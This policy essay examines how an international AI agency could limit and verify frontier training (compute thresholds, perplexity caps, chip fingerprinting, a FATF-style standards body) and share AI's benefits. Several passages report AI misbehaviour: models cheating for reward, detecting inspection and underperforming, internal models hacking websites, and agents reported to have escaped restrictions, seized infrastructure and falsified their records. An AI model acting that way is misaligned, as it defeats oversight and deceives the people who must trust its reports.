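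Inspectors could learn more about the model from **computing power**. Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10²⁶ operations on Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip from 2022. Each chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers might get 40% of that in practice. Over 90 days one chip would do about 3 × 10²¹ operations, so the developer would need about 32,000 chips. With cooling, they would draw roughly 45 megawatts, enough for tens of thousands of homes. Satellites and electricity records would make that hard to hide.

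Hausenloy and colleagues chose 10²⁴ operations as the limit for their consortium. A training run of that size would need only about 320 chips and less than half a megawatt, no more than a large office building might use. Inspectors could find a violation much more easily if the limit were 10²⁶.

The amount of computing power a dangerous model requires is also falling. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance drops about tenfold every two years, because researchers find more efficient methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the gain at about sixfold a year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁴ in four years at the slower rate, or in a little over two and a half years at the faster one. By contrast, in ten years a country will still need about as much uranium to make a first bomb as it does now.

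Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. An agency that inspected only larger training runs would have missed them. Outsiders have also usually overestimated how much computing power Anthropic used, so an agency that relied on outside estimates could get the figures badly wrong.

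An agency could lower its limit every year, but it would then have to watch more developers, many of them harmless. It would also miss whatever a developer did after training. A company can often get better answers from a finished model by letting it work for longer or by running thousands of copies together.

Chips still matter. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to try out new methods. A limit on the total number of chips in a country might slow algorithmic progress, whereas a limit on the size of each training run would leave developers free to run as many experiments as they liked. The national limit would also be easier to check, but it would restrict everyone else who uses the same chips, including hospitals and weather services, and few governments would accept that.

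### Limits on what a model can do

An agency could instead test what a model can do, regardless of how its developer built it. For example, it could test whether the model can break into a well-defended network or help a beginner make a biological weapon. Many companies already promise extra precautions when a model reaches a capability threshold of this kind. The Korea Times reports that nine of the twelve leading companies have set such thresholds, but they share no benchmark. One company could therefore treat a model as dangerous while another released a similar one.

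On November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI laboratories agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Before passing each limit, a laboratory would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), they suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick.

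To calculate it, a tester gives the model a passage one word at a time. (In practice the units are often parts of words.) Before each word appears, the model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. If it gave the actual words probabilities of p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a passage has four words and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The product is 0.01 and the perplexity is about 3.2, as though the model had been choosing among roughly three equally likely words each time. A better model that gave them probabilities of 0.6, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.3 would have a perplexity of about 1.9. Because better models have lower perplexity, a limit would set the lowest perplexity a laboratory's model may reach.

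The measure is attractive for an agency because it gives a single number, takes few resources to calculate, and lets inspectors check it on a passage the developer has never seen. It reflects better algorithms as well as extra computing power, so a developer could not get round it just by training more efficiently.

Kaplan published Anthropic's figures on this measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that it misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. It can make the model much better at programming or planning without improving its ability to predict the next word. A laboratory that had reached the perplexity limit could therefore keep making its model more powerful through reinforcement learning, which sometimes teaches models to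 cheat to earn the reward.

Tests of particular dangerous abilities avoid this problem but have others. It is easier to prove that a model has an ability than that it lacks one, since somebody may later get more out of the same model with better instructions or extra tools. A developer could also train its model to fail, and a model, unlike uranium, might detect that it is being inspected and perform below its ability.

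The best arrangement would probably use several measures. Computing power could determine which developers have to report, test results could determine what precautions they need, and incident reports could reveal some of the problems the tests miss. But each added measure gives governments more to negotiate before the agency can act.

### Whom the agency would inspect

Most of the IAEA's inspections take place in countries that do not have nuclear weapons. An AI agency that worked the same way would inspect countries like Kenya and Norway and leave out the ones that build frontier models. But the agency needs to inspect those countries, which have more to hide and are better able to refuse.

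If a dozen companies do most of the dangerous work, an AI agency would have far fewer organisations to watch than the IAEA, which inspects more than 1,400 places. Their main data centres are enormous, and companies that rent out computing power keep records of their customers. An agency could do a lot with a modest staff if those companies had to show it their records.

Inspectors would also have to examine unreleased models. In July 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that internal models had hacked other organisations' websites, according to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. Both companies paused training and mostly resumed it after strengthening their safeguards. The leaders who signed the Call cite such incidents and ask for mandatory testing before deployment. But if deployment means release to the public, this testing can come too late, because a model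 can do damage during development. An agency would need access from the start of training, which few companies would want to give foreign officials.

Access also creates a risk for the country, because an inspector who can copy a model's weights can steal a product that cost billions of dollars to develop, and perhaps a military advantage. Inspection posed a similar risk in the 1946 talks, but AI may offer a better way to avoid it.

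### Checking a training run without seeing the model

Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a system for checking large training runs without handing the model to the inspectors. It has several steps:

1. Every so often, each chip records a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. The fingerprint is a short code that changes completely if the weights change at all, but nobody can work out the weights from it.
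2. The developer keeps a record of the training run, including the data, the program and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors choose some chips at random and read the fingerprints.
4. The developer shows which part of its record accounts for each fingerprint. A computer that both sides trust repeats small parts of the training to check that the record is true.

Inspectors would not have to check every chip. If a secret run uses a fraction f of the chips and they sample m of them, the chance of picking at least one that took part is

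1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

Suppose a country has a million registered chips and a developer secretly uses 20,000 of them, or 2%. A random sample of 150 chips would give inspectors a 95% chance of including at least one of those chips, and a sample of 228 would give them a 99% chance. If the developer used only 320 chips, inspectors would need to sample more than 9,000 for a 95% chance. Better algorithms therefore weaken this system too, since a dangerous run would need fewer chips and could be hidden among a larger number of ordinary ones.

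The calculation also assumes that every chip is registered and records its fingerprints accurately. Older chips may be unable to record them, and a government with good engineers might be able to tamper with new ones. Shavit's system therefore depends on tracking chips from the factory.

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) compare ten ways of detecting secret data centres or training runs. A country can use some of them, such as satellite images, energy monitoring, customs data and informants, without the other side's permission. Others require access to data centres, chip factories or developers. The rest depend on the hardware, such as chips that report their location. Wasil and colleagues describe ways to evade each method, but a cheat would have to evade several at once. If three independent methods each had a 40% chance of catching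 a violation, together they would have a 78% chance, but that would fall close to zero if one trick defeated all three.

People disagree about whether this is good enough. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) rejects the claim that the United States has to race because it could never check on China. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* discusses an agreement to slow down once AI reaches certain risk thresholds. It expresses doubt that Washington would accept a freeze it could not confirm, or that Beijing would stop while American companies were ahead.

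Better inspection would resolve only the doubt about whether compliance can be confirmed. If China were behind, its leaders would learn from perfect inspection that both sides had stopped and that China was stuck in second place. A treaty might let the weaker side catch up to an agreed level, but the stronger side would have to accept losing its lead. Ho and colleagues expect monitoring to be very difficult across major geopolitical divides, though they think great powers may share an interest in safety. They also think countries in smaller rivalries could agree more easily.

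How much certainty states need depends on what they could gain by cheating. In the ten-state example, a 25% chance of detection each year was enough to prevent cheating if governments valued next year's payoff at least 80% as much as this year's. But that result depended on a long series of similar years. If a country believed that one secret training run could give it a permanent lead, it would care very little about losing the others' cooperation later, and inspectors would have to catch the run before it finished.

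### When states would meet and who would decide

The institution in the Call would convene states when AI crossed capability thresholds. This power is modest but could be useful. A meeting binds nobody, so governments can agree to attend without promising to obey a majority. The thresholds would also spare them from deciding, during a crisis, whether the situation was serious enough to talk.

The threshold would have to be set well below the dangerous level, because governments are slow to act. After the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025, it took another 15 months to report the country to the Security Council. Suppose a dangerous ability doubles every six months and states need the same 15 months to act. The ability would grow nearly sixfold in that time, so the threshold would have to be less than a fifth of the dangerous level. The evidence of danger would be weaker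 at that point, and companies would have good grounds for calling the warning a false alarm.

An agency could shorten the delay by letting its technical staff call the meeting as soon as a test result or incident met published criteria. If states had to vote on whether a threshold had been crossed, the country whose company had crossed it would have a strong reason to stall.

Deciding how to respond to a violation is harder. If the agency relied on the Security Council for strong penalties, as the IAEA does, the United States and China could each veto any penalty against itself. The Council might still act against a smaller country that tried to catch up by unsafe means.

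If the agency made decisions by majority vote, the two leaders could be outvoted and would probably leave or never join. If it required unanimity, either of them could veto decisions to protect its own companies. As a compromise, the agency could set standards unanimously and judge breaches by a vote that excluded the accused country. This resembles Baruch's proposal to remove the veto over punishments, which the Soviet Union rejected.

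### What a breach would cost

An agency that could not use the Security Council would need another way to penalize violations, and restricting chip sales is the obvious candidate. Nobody can build a frontier model without chips, and suppliers can refuse to sell them. A country that broke the rules would still benefit from other countries' caution, but it could lose access to the chip market. This penalty would be much like the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions.

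Suppose every country doubles its computing power each year by buying new chips. If the others stop selling to one of them, it keeps the chips it has, but after a year it has half the computing power it would otherwise have had, and after three years an eighth. This penalty is severe for a country that plans to compete for decades but weak for one that expects to win within six months.

Cutting off access to models works faster. A company can close an account in minutes, and a country whose banks and hospitals relied on foreign AI would feel the effects the same day. But the supplier cannot withdraw open models that people have already downloaded, and the threat would do little to sway a country that builds good models of its own.

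It is less certain that suppliers would carry out either threat. A chip company that stops selling loses money, and a rival outside the agreement may take its customers. Either threat is more believable if all the important suppliers act together, which is possible because a few countries control stages of the chip supply chain that nobody else can easily replace. These countries may also want to stop a dangerous project for their own safety.

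The United States, Japan and the Netherlands were already restricting sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China before anyone founded an agency, so threatening China with those restrictions would give it no reason to comply. The suppliers could offer to lift them if China accepted inspection, but they imposed them partly to keep China behind, and lifting them would defeat that purpose.

Middle-sized countries may have more leverage as customers. LaForge and Orr, as summarised by PYMNTS, suggest that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the members of the EU make access to their combined markets depend on testing before deployment and independent audits. Companies would probably accept fairly cheap tests to reach that many customers, but they would be less likely to give up a lead in superintelligence. Similarly, modest tariffs in Nordhaus's climate club worked for modest carbon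 prices but failed when the price was too high.

### Whether the IAEA is the right model

Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, a British think tank, argued in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) that comparing AI governance to nuclear governance is misleading. Nuclear safeguards deal with physical materials that inspectors can identify and measure, whereas AI is software with a vast range of uses. Governments had also seen what nuclear weapons could do, while AI's threat to humanity's existence was still speculative.

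The point about software holds for finished models, because no inspector can account for every copy of a file. It is less convincing for the making of a frontier model, which requires buildings, electricity and thousands of chips. An agency could therefore hope to find out about a dangerous model before it was finished. It would have little chance of containing one after a leak, whereas inspectors can sometimes get missing uranium back.

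The evidence of danger has also changed since 2023. Robert Trager, who works on international AI governance at Oxford, describes in Foreign Affairs how about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped their restrictions in spring 2026, took over part of the company's infrastructure and broke into Hugging Face, a large repository of AI models (Trager 2026). Nobody had told them to do it, and they falsified the records of what they had done. Governments can now discuss loss of control using a real incident instead of thought experiments, though this one was far from a threat to humanity's existence.

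Akash Wasil's *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (2024), in Lawfare, examines the IAEA's history. There are many reasons in that history not to copy the agency. The IAEA began with weak inspection powers, and it has never controlled the weapons of the strongest states. The NPT came 13 years after its founding, and the Additional Protocol 27 years after that. An AI agency that developed at the same speed would get its full powers around 2066.

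Supporters of an agreement have some unexpected allies inside AI companies. Anthropic has called for "a lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing as soon as possible", in a statement that the Center for American Progress quotes, and OpenAI's chief scientist has also favoured coordinating to slow down. Continuations argues that coordination would leave every AI company better off, because customers will need years to absorb what current models can do, while the cost of racing keeps growing. If so, companies would mainly need assurance that their rivals were slowing down too, and an inspector could supply it.

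This argument is too optimistic, because a company that is behind may hope to overtake the leader, and one that needs investors may have to keep promising better models. Developers also risk little by publicly supporting a slowdown while there is no agreement to sign. Still, their requests for verification matter, because IAEA inspections work much better when plant operators cooperate.

### A standards body with no inspectors

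Trager thinks there is little hope of a binding treaty on the pace of AI development for now, and proposes a body that could start within months. It would set safety standards, check whether countries had written them into law, and certify those that had. It would not send inspectors to companies. The proposal develops an earlier plan by Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023), who suggested certifying whole countries and restricting exports of specialised hardware to those that failed certification.

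Trager's main model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering. The G7 created it in 1989 through a short paragraph in a summit declaration rather than a treaty. It reviews countries' laws and regulators, and puts countries that fall short on a grey list or, in the worst cases, a black list. Its members must make their banks look more closely at transactions with blacklisted countries. A bank that handles a risky client badly can face billions of dollars in fines, so many banks stop doing business in those countries. FATF has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 countries and territories have promised to apply its standards.

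The AI version would work the same way. Its standards might ban models that pose serious biological risks, require outside evaluations, and allow AI to design its own successors only under strict supervision. If a country fell short, members could refuse to import its AI products or to export chips, cloud computing and the best models to it. The Netherlands could withhold the machines that print chips, Germany optical equipment, South Korea memory, and Japan and Taiwan chipmaking materials. Germany and the Netherlands signed the Call at its launch, but Japan and South Korea did not.

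According to a Bulgarian news summary of the article, *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*, the body would learn about companies from the firms that rent out computing power. These firms would look for suspicious activity on their systems and report it, as banks report suspicious payments. Because every member would impose the same duty, no firm would need to fear losing customers to a less watchful competitor. Over time, the members could build a worldwide register of computing power.

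This design avoids much of the trouble with inspection, because foreign officials never enter a data centre and so have no chance to steal a model there. Laws are public, so anyone can check whether a country requires its companies to report incidents. The body could also revise its standards quickly, as FATF did when it adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the September 11 attacks in 2001. An agency whose limits were written into a treaty might take years to change them while algorithms kept improving.

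There is good evidence that FATF's lists hurt the countries on them. Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated in an International Monetary Fund paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, that grey-listing reduced the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Most governments would change a law to avoid that, but good laws don't always change what people do. In a 2022 review of its own system, FATF found that 76% of countries had satisfactorily adopted its standards, up from 36% in 2012, but many still struggled to make them work. Countries can take a decade to improve their enforcement against money laundering, but they might not have that time with frontier AI, because a single failure of enforcement could be catastrophic.

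FATF has also been gentler with powerful countries. In 2016 its reviewers gave the United States their lowest rating for its rules on identifying who really owns companies, but FATF never put the country on a list. A listing works because banks are afraid of losing access to dollars, so it was unlikely to be effective against the United States. An AI standards body would have a similar weakness, because it would need Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to withhold supplies from the United States, which all three rely on for their defence.

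Trager proposes bringing in both leading countries, the United States and China. According to the Bulgarian summary, they would have permanent seats in a core group that decided by consensus, but would not be exempt from the rules. They would have commercial reasons to join, because certification would help them sell their technology abroad. Trump also said in November that he and Xi Jinping had agreed to introduce joint safeguards. Trager thinks the body would be worth having even if the two countries stayed out, since their companies would have to follow its rules to keep their access to markets and supplies in Europe, India, East Asia and the Gulf.

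Consensus would give each of them a veto in practice, so the standards would be no stricter than the more reluctant of the two would accept. That might still be better than having none. In the ten-state example, a treaty for half the ideal amount needed only a fifth of the penalty and achieved about 70% of the gain. Rules on testing and incident reports could work similarly, since they would burden a developer far less than stopping would. But contributions in that example are assumed to add up, and half the necessary care may be worth much less if the danger comes from one reckless project.

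Trager accepts that the body could not offer checks as strong as those on nuclear material, or stop secret government programmes, unless states later added chip tracking and on-site inspections. Until then, a government could pass the required laws, receive its certificate and still train a forbidden model in a military data centre.

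## An AI agency as distributor of benefits

The standards body that Trager proposes could make frontier AI safer without providing diagnostic models to clinics that cannot pay for them. Other proposals would have an international agency share AI as well as make it safer, which is what the IAEA's founders wanted for nuclear technology. Many supporters of these proposals believe that people everywhere are entitled to a share of what AI produces.

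### What everyone might be owed

In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of London surgeons, developed forceps for difficult births and kept them secret for more than three generations. Volvo, by contrast, let other carmakers use the three-point seat belt free of charge after one of its engineers invented it in 1959. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) gives five arguments that everyone is morally entitled to benefit from transformative technologies, which may include advanced AI. Benefit here means goods, services or money that reach a person, rather than just a chance to obtain them.

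The most urgent claim to AI's benefits rests on human rights. Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone the right to "share in scientific advancement and its benefits", and people also have rights to food, health and education, which depend on technology. If AI became the best practical way to meet those needs, whoever controlled it would have a duty to help. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that AI is not yet necessary to meet most of these needs, and that the claim no longer applies once people's basic needs are met.

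An argument from beneficence, the duty to do good, has no such limit. If a developer can do enormous good with little sacrifice, it would be wrong not to. One objection is that advanced AI costs a great deal to build. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that the cost should be weighed against the gain, though they acknowledge that some philosophers think a large enough sacrifice is always optional.

Their next argument is about luck. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is 15 times more likely to die before the age of five than one born in a rich country, and no child chooses where to be born. Many people who find this unfair still doubt that it creates duties for those who did not cause it. They might also ask why anyone should share technology instead of sending money. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that rich countries are not sending enough money, and that access to technology has a large effect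 on whether a country's economy grows.

AI developers also draw on centuries of mathematics, publicly funded science and other people's data, so they owe something to everyone who keeps that stock of knowledge growing. A small child or a fisherman on a remote island may not have contributed, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh say that nobody can measure each person's contribution, so the best practical course is to include everyone. The fifth argument is that the rules of the world economy favour rich countries, and that those who gain from unfair rules should help put things right. This duty falls first on wealthy governments, and on technology companies mainly when governments fail to act.

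The argument from beneficence is probably the strongest, because it covers everyone and does not depend on a disputed history of who contributed what. The argument from shared knowledge seems to apply too widely. A bakery also relies on centuries of other people's discoveries, and few would say it owes the whole world a share of its profits. AI differs in how much good it might do, and that is a reason from beneficence, not from shared knowledge.

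Even if all five arguments succeed, they show only that inventors may not keep the whole benefit. Inventors could still get more than others, and Gabriel (of Google DeepMind) and Kasirzadeh leave open how much everyone else should get and through which institutions. Even if those questions were settled, under the consent rule nobody could make an unwilling country share what it owes.

### Sharing what it takes to build AI

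*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) describes three things that could be shared: the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and money.

The resources needed to develop AI include computing power, data, trained people and knowledge of methods. Governments could buy chips for a common pool, much as European countries share the physics laboratory CERN, or pay cloud companies to give developers in poor countries free computing time. Charities, development banks or the cloud companies themselves could also fund this access. Local developers would gain first, and other people would gain if those developers built something useful, such as a model for a language that large companies neglect.

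In November 2026, participants at a summit in Barbados proposed regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, to give every country a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). On the assumptions in the last section, a pool of 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in about a month, which might produce a good model for local languages. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take nearly eight years. A pool of this size would therefore add little to the risk of a dangerous frontier model, but the region would still rely on foreign frontier models.

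The risk grows with the size of the pool and with improvements in algorithms. Dennis and colleagues point out that a cloud company can check what kind of work its customers are doing and cut them off, which is harder once the chips are in another country. Recipients may prefer to own the chips for the same reason.

Chips are also of little use without skilled people and supporting services. Dennis and colleagues cite figures showing that in 2022 only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India had stayed there, and that in 2023 only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa used the internet. They propose starting with internet connections, which create little danger and help people whether or not AI turns out as expected.

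Governments could pay for some of this through a global fund, which a UN advisory body recommended in September 2024. A later UN report on financing warned that without help many countries would merely consume AI that others had designed, or supply the raw materials for it. In February 2026 Guterres set a target of $3 billion to pay for skills, data, affordable computing power and support for local developers. He said this was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue (UN News, 2026).

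That is true of the very largest companies, but the sum is also small compared with the need. Divided among the nearly 7 billion people in developing countries, it comes to less than 50 cents per person. The whole fund would buy 100,000 H100s at $30,000 each, with nothing left for buildings, electricity or staff. The fund would still be far larger than most existing efforts. In 2024, for example, the United States pledged $100 million to a partnership for spreading AI in developing countries.

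The UN's options for raising the money are voluntary. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* lists contributions from cryptocurrency exchanges, joint projects with development banks, and debt relief for countries that agree to spend on AI skills. Another option is to issue bonds backed by donors' promises. If donors promised $100 million a year for ten years, the fund could borrow about $770 million at 5% interest and spend it immediately. But the bonds would only make the donations available sooner, and investors would have to believe that the donors would keep paying.

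By late November 2026 the fund was still a proposal. The UN had made more progress on a network for sharing AI training and expertise, which had 27 centres, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to raise the fund's $3 billion.

### Sharing finished systems

Most people who could benefit from AI need a cheap model that works in their language and runs on the phone they own, but they don't need to train one. Dennis and colleagues think markets may provide much of this without an agency, since prices have been falling and people in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models.

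Price can still be a barrier. In January 2025 ChatGPT's standard paid plan cost $20 a month everywhere, or $240 a year, which is at least a fifth of the average income in a low-income country. Companies often have a commercial reason to charge less in poorer places. If serving a customer costs $2 a month and someone in Malawi can afford $4, the company makes $2 by charging that person $4 and nothing by charging $20. But it is hard to stop richer customers from pretending to be in Malawi. Dennis and colleagues reported that no leading AI company had adopted this kind of pricing, but later in 2025 OpenAI introduced a more limited plan in India for less than $5 a month.

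Governments could also subsidise access, though they often do so to help their own exporters. The US export bank provided nearly $8 million between 2020 and 2023 to help poorer countries buy American AI. This benefits users as well as American companies, but the bank has no reason to support a better product made elsewhere.

Markets do worst where customers are poor and need something that nobody else will buy, such as a tool that identifies cassava diseases and gives advice in a minority language. For these cases, Ho and colleagues suggest a "Frontier AI Collaborative", a partnership of governments and companies that would buy or develop AI systems and distribute them to people whom the industry serves badly. Its members and international development programmes would fund it. It would work with local businesses and charities to find out what people need, set fair prices, and help with training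 and equipment.

A Collaborative that bought access to existing models would be much cheaper than one that built its own. Dennis and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power for a single leading training run could cost $1 billion by 2027, a third of the UN fund's target. But a buyer depends on what companies are willing to sell, and they may withhold their best models from all outsiders.

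A workshop at Oxford produced several ideas that depend less on the leading companies. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) recommends public AI infrastructure similar to India's digital payments system, with open models and datasets in many languages that other countries could adapt. It also recommends patent pools, in which owners license their patents together on easy terms. Such pools have helped poor countries get cheaper medicines, but they would probably do less for AI, because a drug's patent explains how to make the drug, while a company can protect a model by keeping its weights secret.

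How people get access also affects what happens if the supplier or the user behaves badly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes two ways for a US-led project to share its model with allied countries. Users could connect to the project directly, or the project could send the model to a licensed company in each country to run for local users. Publishing the model's weights is a third possibility.

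| Form of access | If the supplier wants to cut off a country | If a user turns out to be dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Direct connection to the supplier | It can do so at once | The supplier can close the account |
| Model held by a licensed local company | The company may be able to keep running it | The supplier relies on the local company to act |
| Published weights | It cannot | Nobody can take the model back |

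A country that wants protection from foreign pressure will prefer the lower rows of the table, while a supplier worried about misuse will prefer the top one. An agency could narrow the disagreement by setting access rules for each system based on how easily it could be misused. A tool that only recognises crop diseases could be open to everyone, because criminals would gain little from it. Access to a model that can break into computer networks might require an account and a check on the user.

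### Sharing the money

Money is more flexible than chips or models because a village can use it to buy a well if it needs one more than a chatbot. Sharing money also doesn't directly spread dangerous capabilities, although a repressive government could spend its share on surveillance.

Suppose AI companies made a combined profit of $1 trillion a year and gave away 1% of it, or $10 billion. Each person's share would depend on how an agency divided the money.

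| Rule for dividing $10 billion | What one person would get in a year |
|---|---|
| Equally among all 8.2 billion people | About $1.20 |
| Equally among the poorest tenth | About $12.20 |
| Equally among the 193 UN members, then among each country's people | Less than 4 cents in India, about $5,200 in Tuvalu |

The cost of identifying and paying 8.2 billion people could easily use up the $1.20 due to each. Giving the money to the poorest tenth, many of whom live on less than $3 a day, would do much more good but would still add little to their annual income. Paying each of them an extra $1 a day would cost about $300 billion a year, or 30% of the assumed profit. Voluntary gifts on the scale of ordinary corporate charity would fall far short of that amount.

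Cullen O'Keefe and others proposed the Windfall Clause, a legally binding promise by a company to give away part of its profits if they ever passed a very high threshold, such as a set fraction of world output. The company would make the promise early, when it was unlikely to have to pay and the good publicity was worth having. A related proposal is the Windfall Trust, which would receive a share of the returns from advanced AI and hold it for everyone alive.

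World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so if the clause applied only to profits above a threshold of 1% of that, a company making $1 trillion in profit would owe nothing. The clause is insurance against a future in which a few companies earn a large part of the world's income. It would do nothing for people who lose their jobs or fall behind while profits stay below the threshold.

Early promises may also not last. OpenAI originally capped what its investors could earn and assigned anything above the cap to its nonprofit parent. Dennis and colleagues note that the company came under pressure to change this structure to attract investors. When it restructured in 2025, it dropped the cap and gave the nonprofit about a quarter of its shares. The nonprofit could get more from these shares than under the old arrangement if profits are merely large, but it would get far less if they are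 enormous.

Governments could tax AI profits and increase foreign aid, which would depend on the goodwill of voters rather than companies. Rich countries have long accepted a UN target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid, but in 2023 only five of 31 donor countries exceeded it.

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes spreading the gains through ownership instead. Companies developing AGI would sell shares to people and governments around the world, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. Anyone could buy shares with one vote each, but shares with ten or 1,000 votes might be available only to citizens of countries that had accepted rules for responsible AI. Investors would pay for this and bear the losses if the companies failed.

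Bostrom's main comparison is with an American government project, using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if everyone has the same and close to 1 if one person has everything. If the project belonged equally to all Americans and to nobody else, its ownership would have a Gini coefficient of about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for ownership of the world's shares today.

Both figures are extremely high. If a company whose ownership has a Gini coefficient of 0.91 put 10% of its shares in a trust owned equally by everyone on Earth, the coefficient would fall to about 0.82. That is a larger drop than Bostrom gets by choosing open investment over nationalisation. The poorest half of humanity would then own at least 5% of the company, compared with almost nothing if they had to buy shares themselves.

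Bostrom concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence as shareholders, but says they would probably have even less under the realistic alternatives. He hopes charities and governments would buy shares on their behalf. His proposal's main strength is that it requires no treaty, since people around the world can already buy shares in several of the companies involved. It might also make foreign governments less hostile to a leading company, because their own citizens would lose money if it failed.

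### Access in exchange for safety rules

Sharing benefits can also help get countries to accept safety rules. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combines three aims: redistributing AI's economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. *Sharing the AI Windfall* describes a similar plan, O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", in which countries receive benefits to make up for the burden of regulating AI and helping stop the spread of its most dangerous forms.

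A finished AI model suits this bargain because access to it is a club good. In the ten-state example, a treaty for half the ideal effort needed a penalty of 8 to stop countries from leaving. Membership benefits worth 8 would have the same effect, as long as countries lost them when they left.

But those benefits are a reason to join only if a country cannot get them elsewhere. Suppose access to the best model is worth 10 to a country, a free open model is worth 7, and obeying the safety rules takes away 2. Joining adds 3 and takes away 2, so the country joins. If the open model improves until it is worth 9, joining adds only 1 and the country stays out. A rival power that offered a similar model without conditions would have the same effect.

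The bargain therefore works best on countries that want AI but do not build frontier models. Most of them would give up little by passing safety laws, and their cooperation would help stop chip smuggling and AI misuse. The bargain gives the United States and China almost no reason to accept limits, since they already have the best models. Nuclear technical cooperation has a similar weakness, because it matters least to governments that are rich and determined enough to build a bomb.

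Dennis and colleagues cite research suggesting that sharing technology with a country that is behind can draw it into a race. Suppose winning would be worth 100 to that country and taking part would cost 20. With a 10% chance of winning, it expects to lose 10, so it stays out. If shared technology raises its chance to 30%, it expects to gain 10 and enters. If the leader also promised 15 to countries that stayed out, this one would stay out, provided it believed the promise. Money and finished products are therefore safer to offer a potential rival than the means to build frontier models.

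Recipients face a different danger, that an offer can turn into a threat. Dennis and colleagues describe how a leading state could impose new trade restrictions and then offer to relax them for countries that did as it wanted. Those countries would gain only access to what they could already buy before the restrictions. Even a generous offer may become a threat once schools and tax offices rely on the model. Using several suppliers and keeping an open model ready as a backup would make it harder for one government to exploit that reliance.

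Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, expect US-China rivalry to turn benefit-sharing into a way of winning allies. They suggest that countries with large markets should set their own terms, and note that India was OpenAI's second-largest market. India might be able to insist on training, local data centres and some control over the systems it uses. Tuvalu could not do this alone, but it could join a group of buyers.

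Customers can use the same leverage to demand safety. In November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call before selling in a market, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Under this version of the bargain, countries without frontier AI would set the conditions.

### How COVAX fell short

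The largest recent attempt to share a new technology with the whole world was COVAX. The vaccine alliance Gavi, WHO and the epidemic research coalition CEPI set it up in 2020. Countries would pool their orders for COVID-19 vaccines, so that none depended on a single vaccine working. Rich countries would pay for their own doses, and donors would pay for those going to 92 poorer countries and territories. COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, and at first to cover 20% of each country's people.

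COVAX's first shipment to a country that relied on donors reached Ghana on February 24, 2021, 11 weeks after Britain had begun vaccinating. By the middle of May, COVAX had shipped about 65 million doses instead of the 170 million it had planned. By the end of the year it had delivered a little over 900 million, less than half of its target, and fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

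Rich countries had made their own deals with manufacturers before COVAX had enough money to compete. Canada reserved enough doses to vaccinate its people several times over, and then also took some from COVAX. COVAX relied heavily on one supplier, the Serum Institute of India. When infections surged in India in spring 2021, the country kept its vaccines at home, and large exports to COVAX did not resume until November. Rich countries later donated their spare doses, but often close to the expiry date. In December 2021 alone, poorer countries turned down more than 100 million doses, mainly for that reason.

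COVAX still did a great deal of good. By the time it closed at the end of 2023, it had delivered nearly 2 billion doses to 146 countries and territories, including about three-quarters of the doses that low-income countries received. By one estimate, it had prevented 2.7 million deaths in the poorer countries it supplied. But many doses arrived after most people had caught the virus, when they were less useful.

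AI would avoid part of this problem, because a company can give another country access to a finished model in minutes. But running the model takes computing power, and in a shortage suppliers would probably serve their own countries first. If a wave of AI-driven cyberattacks hit the United States, its government might reserve the best defensive models and the chips that run them for American networks, much as India kept its vaccines.

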